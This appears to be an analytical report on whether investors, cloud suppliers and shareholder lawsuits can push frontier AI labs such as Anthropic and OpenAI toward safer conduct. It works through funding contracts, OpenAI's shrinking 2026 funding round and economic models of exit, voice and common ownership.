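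Broadcom's loans normally carry 9% interest a year, but a loan issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carries 13%, according to Rijo. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion for rent during such a period, it would owe about $43 million more than at the normal rate after a year. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which has over $100 billion in cash and could pay the rent without borrowing. It would matter more to a lab that was short of money and had no cheaper lender.

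### Does any condition concern safety?

The published funding conditions concern only revenue, chips, computing capacity, commercial agreements, listing plans and the usual legal requirements for selling shares. However, the companies have blacked out large parts of the contracts. Rijo found that Anthropic had withheld Google's revenue targets, the capacity figures that determine some of Amazon's funding, and chip prices.

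Amazon withheld the definitions of the milestone, a "Material Breach" and a "Specified Event" in its letter to OpenAI. A Specified Event could apparently delay Amazon's payment until the event ended, and OpenAI had to report one within two business days of its senior managers learning about it. The term might refer to a lawsuit, a regulator's intervention or a serious accident with a model. A legal obstacle seems more likely because the same clause covers delays in getting regulatory approval, but that is a guess.

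US securities rules allow a company to withhold contract terms that it treats as private and considers immaterial to its own investors. Amazon could perhaps have withheld a safety condition on those grounds. But both labs advertise their commitment to safety, and they would have had good reason to publicise a deal in which the investor paid only if they kept that commitment. There is probably no such condition, though the public documents do not rule one out.

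### Control over chips and cloud capacity

Strategic investors can also pressure a lab through the computing power they sell it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It had used its power to demand confidential documents from the companies.

The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to be the lab's exclusive partner. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that a cloud company might limit the computing power available to its partner lab. The lab could find it hard to leave because some contracts restricted its dealings with other cloud companies, and moving its software to a different type of chip could take a long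 time.

Depending on the partnership, cloud companies might also see a lab's models, development methods, plans for new chips, and figures on customers and revenue. An employee of one cloud company called this information a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI would need. A cloud company may therefore notice a change in a lab's plans long before a venture fund that receives only quarterly accounts does.

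The FTC presented most of these dangers as possibilities, and its study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis. A supplier that switched off a lab's computers would normally break its contract and have to pay damages. It has more leverage when the lab wants something the contract does not guarantee. Suppose a lab needs another 100,000 chips by March to train its next model. The supplier could offer them to another customer first, or supply them only in return for a concession.

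Amazon has cut off a cloud customer over harm to the public. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. The site was offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, whereas Amazon would risk a huge source of income and the value of its own stake if it cut off Anthropic.

In the clearest recent dispute over a supplier's rights, Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon in March 2026 over their plan to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents, through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft believed the plan might violate its exclusive agreement with OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026).

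Microsoft does not seem to have sued over OpenAI's cloud deal with Amazon. On 27 April, the two companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud, according to BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal*. Microsoft remained the main cloud partner and kept a condition about releasing products first on Azure, its own cloud. Its contract evidently gave it some bargaining power, but not enough to stop OpenAI from selling through Amazon.

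Anthropic has become less dependent on suppliers for credit. It spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale, while $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fell due in the year after September 2026. It could therefore pay that year's bills even if its suppliers stopped lending to it.

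Anthropic cannot use money to replace chips that nobody else can deliver. It buys from several suppliers, so losing one would probably slow its work without stopping it, but even a few months' delay could badly hurt its ability to compete with OpenAI. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### What can an investor do in court?

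An investor who suspects wrongdoing first needs information. Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct by directors. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal documents such as board minutes, and private companies often ask investors to waive it. Contractual information rights usually end when a company lists its shares and starts publishing quarterly accounts. Those accounts would do little to help an investor find out how an unreleased model performed in a safety test.

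Investors can also sue if a company misled them when they bought their shares. Those who bought in a private sale generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, while those who bought in a public offering can recover losses caused by a serious error in the registration statement without proving intent.

Suppose Anthropic had misdescribed its safety testing in its prospectus, and the share price fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion if everyone who bought in the offering claimed. Anthropic could reduce that sum by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Buyers of Class N shares in the private sale generally could not bring this easier kind of claim, because their shares were not part of the registered offering.

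Such a suit punishes a company for misleading investors, not for taking risks. A lab that clearly warned investors it might release a dangerous model would have a good defence if it then released one.

Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee their company's risks. In 2021, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to monitor aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show that directors acted in bad faith. But the Boeing case could be a precedent for shareholders of a lab whose board ignored warnings about a model.

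### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's duties

Both labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which gives them an additional duty that shareholders can try to enforce. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

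Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue to enforce this duty must together own at least 2% of a private company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% would be worth about $17 billion. Before Anthropic listed, 2% of it would also have cost many billions, but afterwards about 24,100 shares at $83 were enough. Amazon's Class N shares should qualify, because the threshold is based on shares rather than votes.

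Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. If Anthropic's board released a model after reading a report that estimated a 2% chance of a serious accident, the directors could argue that the model's benefits to medicine outweighed the risk. A judge might well accept this defense without agreeing with the decision. Only shareholders can sue under this rule, so members of the public who might be harmed cannot.

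PBC status may do more to protect directors from investors who want higher profits. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), legal scholar Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him unsuitable. A PBC's directors could also weigh other people's interests.

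OpenAI's directors have even more protection when they make decisions about safety. As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. If the directors delayed a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, an investor would have little basis for complaining that they had failed to balance safety against profit.

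### Shareholder proposals

Once a company is listed, its shareholders can also ask for a vote on a proposal at the annual meeting. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder had to have held $25,000 of voting shares for a year, or as little as $2,000 for three years. Under that rule, people who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027 to submit a proposal. Holders of non-voting Class N shares could not submit one.

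Boards can usually ignore these proposals even if they pass, although a large vote in favor can embarrass them. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, 37.5% of the votes supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, that asked the company to report on its use of AI. If Anthropic's Class A shares supported a proposal at the same rate and the co-founders opposed it with their Class F share, it would receive only 18.7% of the general vote. Directors would still see that many outside shareholders were worried.

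### Did investors bring Altman back in November 2023?

The best test of investors' informal power came when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. No investor had a seat on that board or a vote on who should be chief executive. OpenAI had told them it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

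Within a day of Altman's firing, investors began pressing for his return. They included Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia, according to press reports based on unnamed sources. Some investors took legal advice about suing the board, although their case would have been weak because the directors' main duty was to the non-profit's mission. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor, said he wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support whatever he did next. That meant the board might face a well-funded new competitor.

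Thrive had a more immediate source of pressure. It was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares and had reportedly not yet sent the money. If it withdrew, many employees would lose the chance to sell their shares. Thrive could not vote against the directors, but it could give employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

The investors' efforts apparently helped to start talks between the directors and Altman over the weekend, but they were not enough to change the directors' decision. On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

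Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The number soon passed 700 and included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them.

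A mass move of employees to Microsoft was a much more serious threat than a lawsuit. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much of their work there. The directors would have kept legal control of an organisation with very few people left. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

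The timing suggests that the employees' threat was decisive. The board had resisted the financial investors for two days but gave way within two days of Microsoft's offer and the letter. Many employees were probably loyal to Altman or angry about how the board had treated him, and might have threatened to leave even without Thrive's encouragement. But without Microsoft's offer, they would have had to find new jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company.

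Microsoft's power came only partly from being an investor. It made the job offer as an employer, and no venture fund could have hired 700 people over a weekend. But the licence that made the offer so threatening came from its investment agreement, so its strategic investment gave it power even though it had no vote.

The episode is weaker evidence that investors will act on safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The investors were trying to protect a valuable company and a chief executive they liked. They might have been just as eager to reverse the decision if the board had fired him over safety.

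### The money tied to OpenAI's restructuring

Investors had a clearer success with OpenAI's corporate structure. Even in October 2024, when OpenAI could choose among investors, they reportedly secured the right to a refund if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank set a tighter deadline in 2025, when it agreed to provide or arrange $40 billion but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank completed its investment in December. This is strong evidence that investors can win a fundamental change even from a lab in high demand. However, OpenAI's management also wanted the change, because the caps on profit made it harder to raise money, so the deadlines may mainly have sped it up. Investors also did not get the end to the non-profit's control that OpenAI had originally proposed. OpenAI abandoned that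 proposal in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and SoftBank stayed in the deal.

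## What changed when OpenAI could not fill its round in late 2026?

Investors had practical as well as formal power in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI cut both the price and the size of a funding round and still could not find enough buyers. Since the release of ChatGPT, its rounds had usually raised more than it planned. Nearly all the evidence about this round comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Bloomberg and other news outlets. The round was still open on 1 December.

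### How the round shrank

Investors started the talks in mid-September by proposing to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to a Bloomberg story carried in The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). OpenAI had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, and the round was meant to fund it in the meantime. One of Bloomberg's sources said investor demand was driving the round.

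| Date (2026) | What happened | Original report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September | OpenAI seeks at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg |
| By 23 October | It cuts the valuation to $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
| 30 October | It cuts the target to about $20 billion | Financial Times |
| 6 November | Investors send the first $11 billion | Bloomberg |
| 1 December | The round is still short and OpenAI has extended the deadline | Financial Times |

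OpenAI cut its valuation by $150 billion after investors pushed back, according to *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026). A week later, some investors reduced their commitments, the Financial Times reported. By its 30 October deadline for commitments, OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI received $11 billion on 6 November and could still raise up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

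OpenAI then turned to its existing shareholders. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" to get them to take part, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). None of the adviser's wealthy clients wanted to invest. The adviser had never seen that happen in an AI lab's round, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (金融界, 2026).

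Demand was weak only relative to what OpenAI was asking. The first $11 billion was more than OpenAI had raised in its whole October 2024 round, and the new valuation of $1.25 trillion was about 47% above the $852 billion of March 2026. It was also close to the $1.2 trillion that investors had suggested in September. OpenAI might have filled the round by agreeing to that valuation at once, but by the time it had come down nearly that far, some investors no longer accepted it.

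### Why did investors hold back?

The Financial Times linked the smaller commitments to a fall in AI shares. On 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost 12% in a day. After such a fall, investors with other AI holdings have less to spend, and they can buy listed AI shares more cheaply instead of investing in OpenAI.

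The falling market does not fully explain why OpenAI could not fill its round. Investors evidently still had plenty of money for a frontier lab, since public investors paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's shares on 19 November. The fall in AI shares was also partly due to concerns about OpenAI. SiliconANGLE attributed one drop, on 8 October, to a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed.

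Anthropic's listing gave investors another use for their money. OpenAI wanted to finish its round before the listing because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to Reuters reporting cited by Dina. For years before the listing, anyone who wanted a large stake in a frontier lab had to accept a private company's terms, but after it they could buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq and sell them the next day. OpenAI made both of its cuts before the listing, so if Anthropic drew money away in October, it was because investors were saving up for its shares.

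Anthropic's listing also gave investors a price to compare with OpenAI's. Some who owned shares in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI should be worth at least 20% less than Anthropic because of its heavier losses and spending, 金融界 reported. Investors had first expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, which by that rule would have valued OpenAI at up to $1.6 trillion, well above what it was asking. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, which lowered OpenAI's maximum to $1.2 trillion. By 1 December Anthropic had slipped to about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI's maximum had fallen to $1.12 trillion.

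This pressure may not have lasted. By 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their listing price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). If that and the earlier figure are both right, the shares had risen by about half within days, and the same 20% rule would value OpenAI at up to $1.7 trillion. Investors whose only objection was OpenAI's price relative to Anthropic's should then have become more willing to buy.

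### Doubts about revenue and spending

OpenAI often describes its sales with annualised revenue, or "run rate", which projects a recent period's sales over a full year. A company that takes in $4.2 billion in its latest month has a run rate of about $50 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, but it expected revenue of only $35 billion for 2026. Both figures can be accurate because its sales were growing fast, but the run rate assumes that sales will stay at their latest level for a year.

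In this case investors had also seen two different run rates. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI told them in September that the figure was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Axios's sources gave a fairly innocent explanation in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), saying that the higher figure counted sales made through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays $100 for OpenAI's models through a cloud company that keeps $20, counting the sale in full adds $100 to revenue and counting only OpenAI's part adds $80, but OpenAI receives the same cash either way. Still, an investor who had used the higher figure to value the shares would have reason to check the other numbers too.

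Anthropic's prospectus probably made those doubts worse. From 26 October investors could read Anthropic's detailed accounts, while OpenAI gave them selected figures. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) notes the same problem in the most quoted comparison between the two. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million comes from its filing, while OpenAI's, about $13.5 billion including pay in shares, comes from press reports. According to a Financial Times passage quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had in its entire history.

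The Information reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, a full $20 billion round would last a little over five months. OpenAI had also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a July report cited by Deutscher. Borrowing was relatively expensive for OpenAI because none of the main credit rating agencies had rated it.

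But high spending alone doesn't explain the change since March well, because OpenAI was already spending heavily when investors promised it $122 billion. They may have expected its growth to catch up with its costs and become less sure by the autumn. The most recent evidence would support their doubts. OpenAI's revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune. OpenAI said its revenue was growing rapidly.

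These causes overlap too much for anyone outside the talks to say how much each mattered. The fall in AI shares has the most direct support, because the Financial Times tied it to investors who had reduced their commitments. But Anthropic's successful sale in the same market suggests that many investors had doubts about OpenAI in particular, at least at the price it wanted.

### What did investors object to, and what did they get?

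| Reported objection | What OpenAI reportedly did |
| --- | --- |
| The valuation was too high | Cut it once, by $150 billion |
| OpenAI relied on annualised revenue | Defended itself with more annualised figures |
| It used non-binding commitments to present its future spending | No change reported |
| Its finances were hard to see into | No change reported |
| It was losing too much money | Forecast revenue of $105 billion for 2027 |

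At the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, a $1 billion investment bought 12% more shares than it would have at $1.4 trillion. Investors also got more time to decide than the 48 hours Anthropic had allowed that spring.

OpenAI answered the criticism by telling the Financial Times that its run rate had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. Those figures may have reassured some investors about its growth, but they would not have satisfied anyone who wanted fuller accounts or a contractual right to see them.

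Besides the price, the best-documented term favoured OpenAI. In late October the Financial Times expected investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, to be the largest backers. The deal would give OpenAI the option, but not the obligation, to lease new computing capacity in the region. If OpenAI used it, the Emirates would gain a very large customer.

None of these reports mentions a board seat, a veto, stronger information rights or a promise about safety, and none quotes an investor citing safety as a reason for holding back. Landymore comes closest, remarking that fear of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections had hurt AI shares in general.

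The investors quoted in the press talked about price and accounts, though they had plenty of opportunity to raise safety. Altman publicly connected safety to OpenAI's fundraising plans in a Bloomberg TV interview on 29 September, saying the company wanted to adjust to more capable models and their safety requirements "without the pressure of being a newly public company". That week OpenAI also announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had failed the company's internal safety standards. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI's technology had been involved in several security incidents, one of which targeted Australian government websites.

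Investors may have asked for other things. The contracts are private, and OpenAI was still negotiating when the Financial Times published its December report. Press reports had missed important terms of Amazon's investment earlier in the year. A fund worried about safety might also have declined to invest, or told OpenAI that the price was too high because that was easier to say.

OpenAI probably had enough cash to refuse demands it disliked. Amazon alone had paid it $50 billion during 2026, more than The Information expected it to use up that year. The half-filled round was embarrassing and might delay some plans, but OpenAI could apparently keep operating while it waited.

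### Comparing 2026 with October 2024

These two rounds are the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI does when demand for its shares is strong or weak.

| | October 2024 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $6.6 billion raised | $11 billion raised by 6 November, against a first target of $30 billion |
| Valuation | $157 billion | $1.25 trillion, cut from $1.4 trillion |
| Who could invest | Reported minimum of $250 million | Wealthy individuals too, through a planned later offering |
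| Backing rivals | OpenAI asked investors not to | No such request reported |
| Reported protection for investors | A refund if OpenAI did not restructure | None |

OpenAI's attitude to investors in rival labs seems to have changed the most. In 2024 Anthropic was on its list of companies for investors to avoid. In October 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026), OpenAI was counting on Coatue as one of the main investors in its round, although Coatue had helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round that February. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which had both backed xAI, also planned to take part. OpenAI was $9 billion short and could hardly turn away everyone who owned shares in a competitor, but it may still have restricted what such investors could see, as Altman described in his declaration.

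More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that investors reportedly won the right to a refund in 2024, when demand was strong, but nothing comparable in 2026, when it was weak. This suggests that weak demand doesn't automatically give investors more rights. Most likely, the 2024 investors wanted the refund right because OpenAI's structure capped their profits. By 2026 OpenAI had removed the caps, and a lower price was a simpler remedy for investors who mainly thought they were paying too much.

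Two rounds are far too few to isolate the effect of investor demand, and much else had changed between them. By late 2026, OpenAI's valuation was eight times as high and it needed far more money. It had become a public benefit corporation and was preparing to list. Anthropic had grown from a much smaller rival into a listed company worth more than OpenAI. The reporting also differs, because some details of the 2024 round came out in court months later, and the 2026 round has had no such scrutiny.

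The March 2026 round is a closer comparison, because OpenAI had the same structure and main rivals then. In that round, investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in about $12 billion in total. The first $11 billion of the autumn round nearly matched that, at a far higher price. The Financial Times listed SoftBank among the investors expected to join the autumn round, but not Amazon or Nvidia. OpenAI may therefore have struggled partly because it was trying to raise $30 billion without another enormous investment from a supplier.

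## Could investors make a lab change its conduct?

Investors made OpenAI accept a lower price in late 2026, apparently to get cheaper shares rather than safer models. To discipline a company, investors must go further and make it change its conduct by penalizing it or credibly threatening to. They can discipline a lab over safety only if they learn what it is doing, want it to stop, have a means of pressure, can make a threat the lab will believe, and act together in large enough numbers.

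Suppose investors in a lab worth $1.25 trillion learn that many of its staff think a model due for release next month is unsafe. Something similar may already have happened. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies had such fears about unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described a dangerously fast-growing gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it.

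### Would investors find out?

Investors can learn of safety disputes at a lab from the news. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and gave up his shares to do so. Coxon said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

However, investors can't tell from a public warning how dangerous a particular model is. The hypothetical lab's managers could reply that most of the staff disagree and that the model passed its tests. An investor with information rights would receive financial accounts and a budget, which wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous. A cloud company that runs the lab's models might know more, but it would still need its own experts to judge whether the warning was right.

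Official disclosures are too general to help investors much. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). That warning would be true whether a release was careful or reckless. A more useful test, proposed in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), is whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Outsiders may not learn the answer until the company misses one.

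### Would they want to stop the release?

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, but an accident could cost other people much more. Suppose the release would earn the invented lab $50 billion. An accident would destroy the lab, costing its shareholders $1.25 trillion, and would cost everyone else $5 trillion. If p is the chance of an accident, shareholders expect to profit as long as

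$50 billion > p × $1.25 trillion

This holds for any p below 4%. If everyone's losses count, the release is worthwhile only when p is below 0.8%, though including the benefits to customers would raise that figure. If the worried staff put the chance at 2%, shareholders could believe them and still want the lab to go ahead, because they would expect to gain $25 billion from a release that would leave people as a whole $75 billion worse off.

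Investors may prefer caution when it is good for business. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and offered it to about 40 organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Paulo Shakarian of Syracuse University argued that this approach would appeal to companies' chief security officers. Richard Whaling of the startup Charlemagne Labs suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. Seven weeks later, investors bought Anthropic shares at more than twice the previous valuation. The company's fast-growing revenue probably explains most of that increase, but investors evidently did not punish it for withholding the model.

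### What changes if investors own several labs?

An accident at one lab could also hurt the others. Customers might stop trusting AI, or governments might halt all large training runs. An investor with shares in several labs would bear some of those losses, and one with shares in every company would bear even more. Economists call this idea universal ownership.

Suppose $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in outside losses would fall on other companies' shareholders. The highest risk worth taking then depends on what the investor owns.

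| Whose losses count | Cost of an accident | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors who own only this lab | $1.25 trillion | 4% |
| Investors who own the same slice of every company | $3.25 trillion | About 1.5% |
| Everyone | $6.25 trillion | 0.8% |

At a 2% risk, only the diversified investors would want to stop the release. Diversified investors also gain less from a release that mostly takes customers away from another lab they own.

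Many of the labs' shareholders are diversified. Venture firms such as Sequoia own shares in rival labs, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June 2026 that most institutional investors would "effectively index" the big AI companies, which means buying shares in each instead of picking a winner.

An investor with small stakes in many labs has less reason to watch any of them closely. Suppose it costs $2 million to hire experts who can judge whether a lab's staff are right. For an investor with $10 billion in the lab, that is 0.02% of its stake. A fund with $200 million in each of five labs would spend $10 million to check them all, or 1% of its holdings. It might reasonably hope that another investor would do the work.

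The best evidence that common owners change what startups do comes from the drug industry. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied drug startups and their venture investors project by project. It found that after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug, a startup was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture funding if the two shared an investor. An earlier draft reported that 39% of the startups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

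The published study found that common owners held back projects at lagging startups, withheld money and redirected the startups' research. The effects were stronger where research cost more, which suggests the investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. They were also stronger where competition was already low, which suggests the investors wanted more market power for the surviving drug. Taylor and colleagues concluded that common ownership appeared to benefit society overall.

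Like these startups, frontier labs have expensive research and few competitors. But in the earlier draft, the effect on competition appeared only in some cases, such as when the venture firm had a larger stake, and most funds own a tiny part of a frontier lab. A venture firm can often leave a small drug company short of money by refusing to pay for its next trial, but no venture firm could do that to OpenAI.

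The drug investors also held back the lagging startup, not the leading one. If the hypothetical lab were ahead of its rivals, investors with the same motives would want the rivals to stop spending. That might reduce the pressure to race, but it would not stop the release.

Common ownership has mixed effects among technology startups. Leccese found that a startup raised more capital if its venture investor had already backed another company in the same business area. The earlier company benefited if the investor backed both in the same year, but otherwise tended to be worse off. These results are about funding, so they provide little evidence about whether common owners would make any of the companies more careful.

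### Voice and exit

The invented lab's investors could try to change its decision in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organisation that has disappointed you, and voice is pressing it to improve. Investors exit by selling shares or refusing to buy more, and they use voice by voting or trying to persuade managers. The two can reinforce each other, because managers have more reason to listen to an investor who might leave.

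*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare exit and voice. In the model, a "dirty" company does harm worth h to the public and can become "clean" by paying a fixed cost d. Society benefits from the change if h is greater than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 (completely selfish) and 1 (caring as much about strangers' money as their own).

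Suppose the shareholders vote on whether the company should become clean. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company votes in favour if

λ × (h − d) > s × d

In the invented case, cancelling the release would cost shareholders their expected gain, d, of $25 billion. The expected harm to other people, h, is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion. Someone who owns 0.01% of the lab would lose $2.5 million by voting to cancel, and would prevent a net loss to society of $75 billion. They would vote to cancel if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about a three-hundredth of a cent. An investor who owns 10% of the lab would have to value a stranger's dollar at more than about three cents.

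In the model, voting is a very powerful way for investors to change a company's conduct, provided most of them care even slightly about other people. Those investors vote for whatever is best for society because each bears so little of the cost. Voting achieves nothing if most investors are completely selfish.

Exit works less well. When responsible investors sell, the share price falls, and selfish investors buy more, which pushes it partway back up. Selling is also worthwhile only for investors who care a lot. If even the most responsible investors are unwilling to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. Exit can even do harm by pushing a company into a change that costs more than the damage it prevents.

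The result for voice depends on investors having a binding vote that they can win. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have no such vote, so their voice is mostly persuasion. Broccardo and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how much harm the company does, but in the invented case the managers and the staff disagree about this.

### What does it cost a lab if investors sell?

When an investor sells existing shares, another investor pays for them and the company loses no cash. Selling can hurt the company only indirectly, by raising its cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract new money. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how large this effect is when socially conscious investors sell shares in companies they consider harmful.

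In their formula, the effect depends on how much of the market's money such investors hold, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' shares move with the rest of the market. Socially conscious investors held less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares moved almost in step with the others, so other investors would switch to them for a tiny discount.

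Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that divestment raised the cost of capital for the companies investors avoided by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On $20 billion of new money, that would add about $880,000 a year. With a much more generous estimate of how much money responsible investors control, the effect was still only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. That would add $16 million a year on the same $20 billion. Knowledge at Wharton reported that such investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point.

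They also checked the formula against actual share prices. When the stock index tracked by the largest social index fund added or dropped a company because the company's social rating had changed, its share price hardly moved.

These figures probably understate what investors could do to a single lab. The estimate is for large, varied groups of companies that investors can easily substitute for each other. A frontier lab has few close substitutes, so the remaining shareholders might demand a bigger discount to buy the shares others sell. Selling has another drawback at any company, including a lab, because the investors who sell for ethical reasons are the ones most likely to press for change, and the buyers probably care less.

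### Paying less compared with refusing to pay

If the invented lab needs new money, its investors can offer a lower price. A lab that raises an amount M at a valuation V before the new money gives up this fraction of the company:

M / (V + M)

A lab that sells $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion gives up 20 / 1,270, or 1.57%, of the company. If investors insist on a valuation 10% lower, $1.125 trillion, the lab gives up 20 / 1,145, or 1.75%. The difference is 0.17% of the company, worth about $2.2 billion if the lab's real value hasn't changed.

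Existing shareholders expected to gain $25 billion from releasing the model, so a discount that costs them $2.2 billion would not persuade them to cancel the release. Investors would have to cut the valuation by about 56%, to around $544 billion, before the discount cost them as much as cancelling. No reported cut to a leading lab's valuation has been close to that large.

A lower share price may influence the people in charge more than this suggests. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so a falling price makes it harder to retain employees. If Anthropic were worth $1.4 trillion, a 10% fall would also cost Dario Amodei about $2.8 billion on paper. He plans to give most of his shares away, but he might still care how much he can give.

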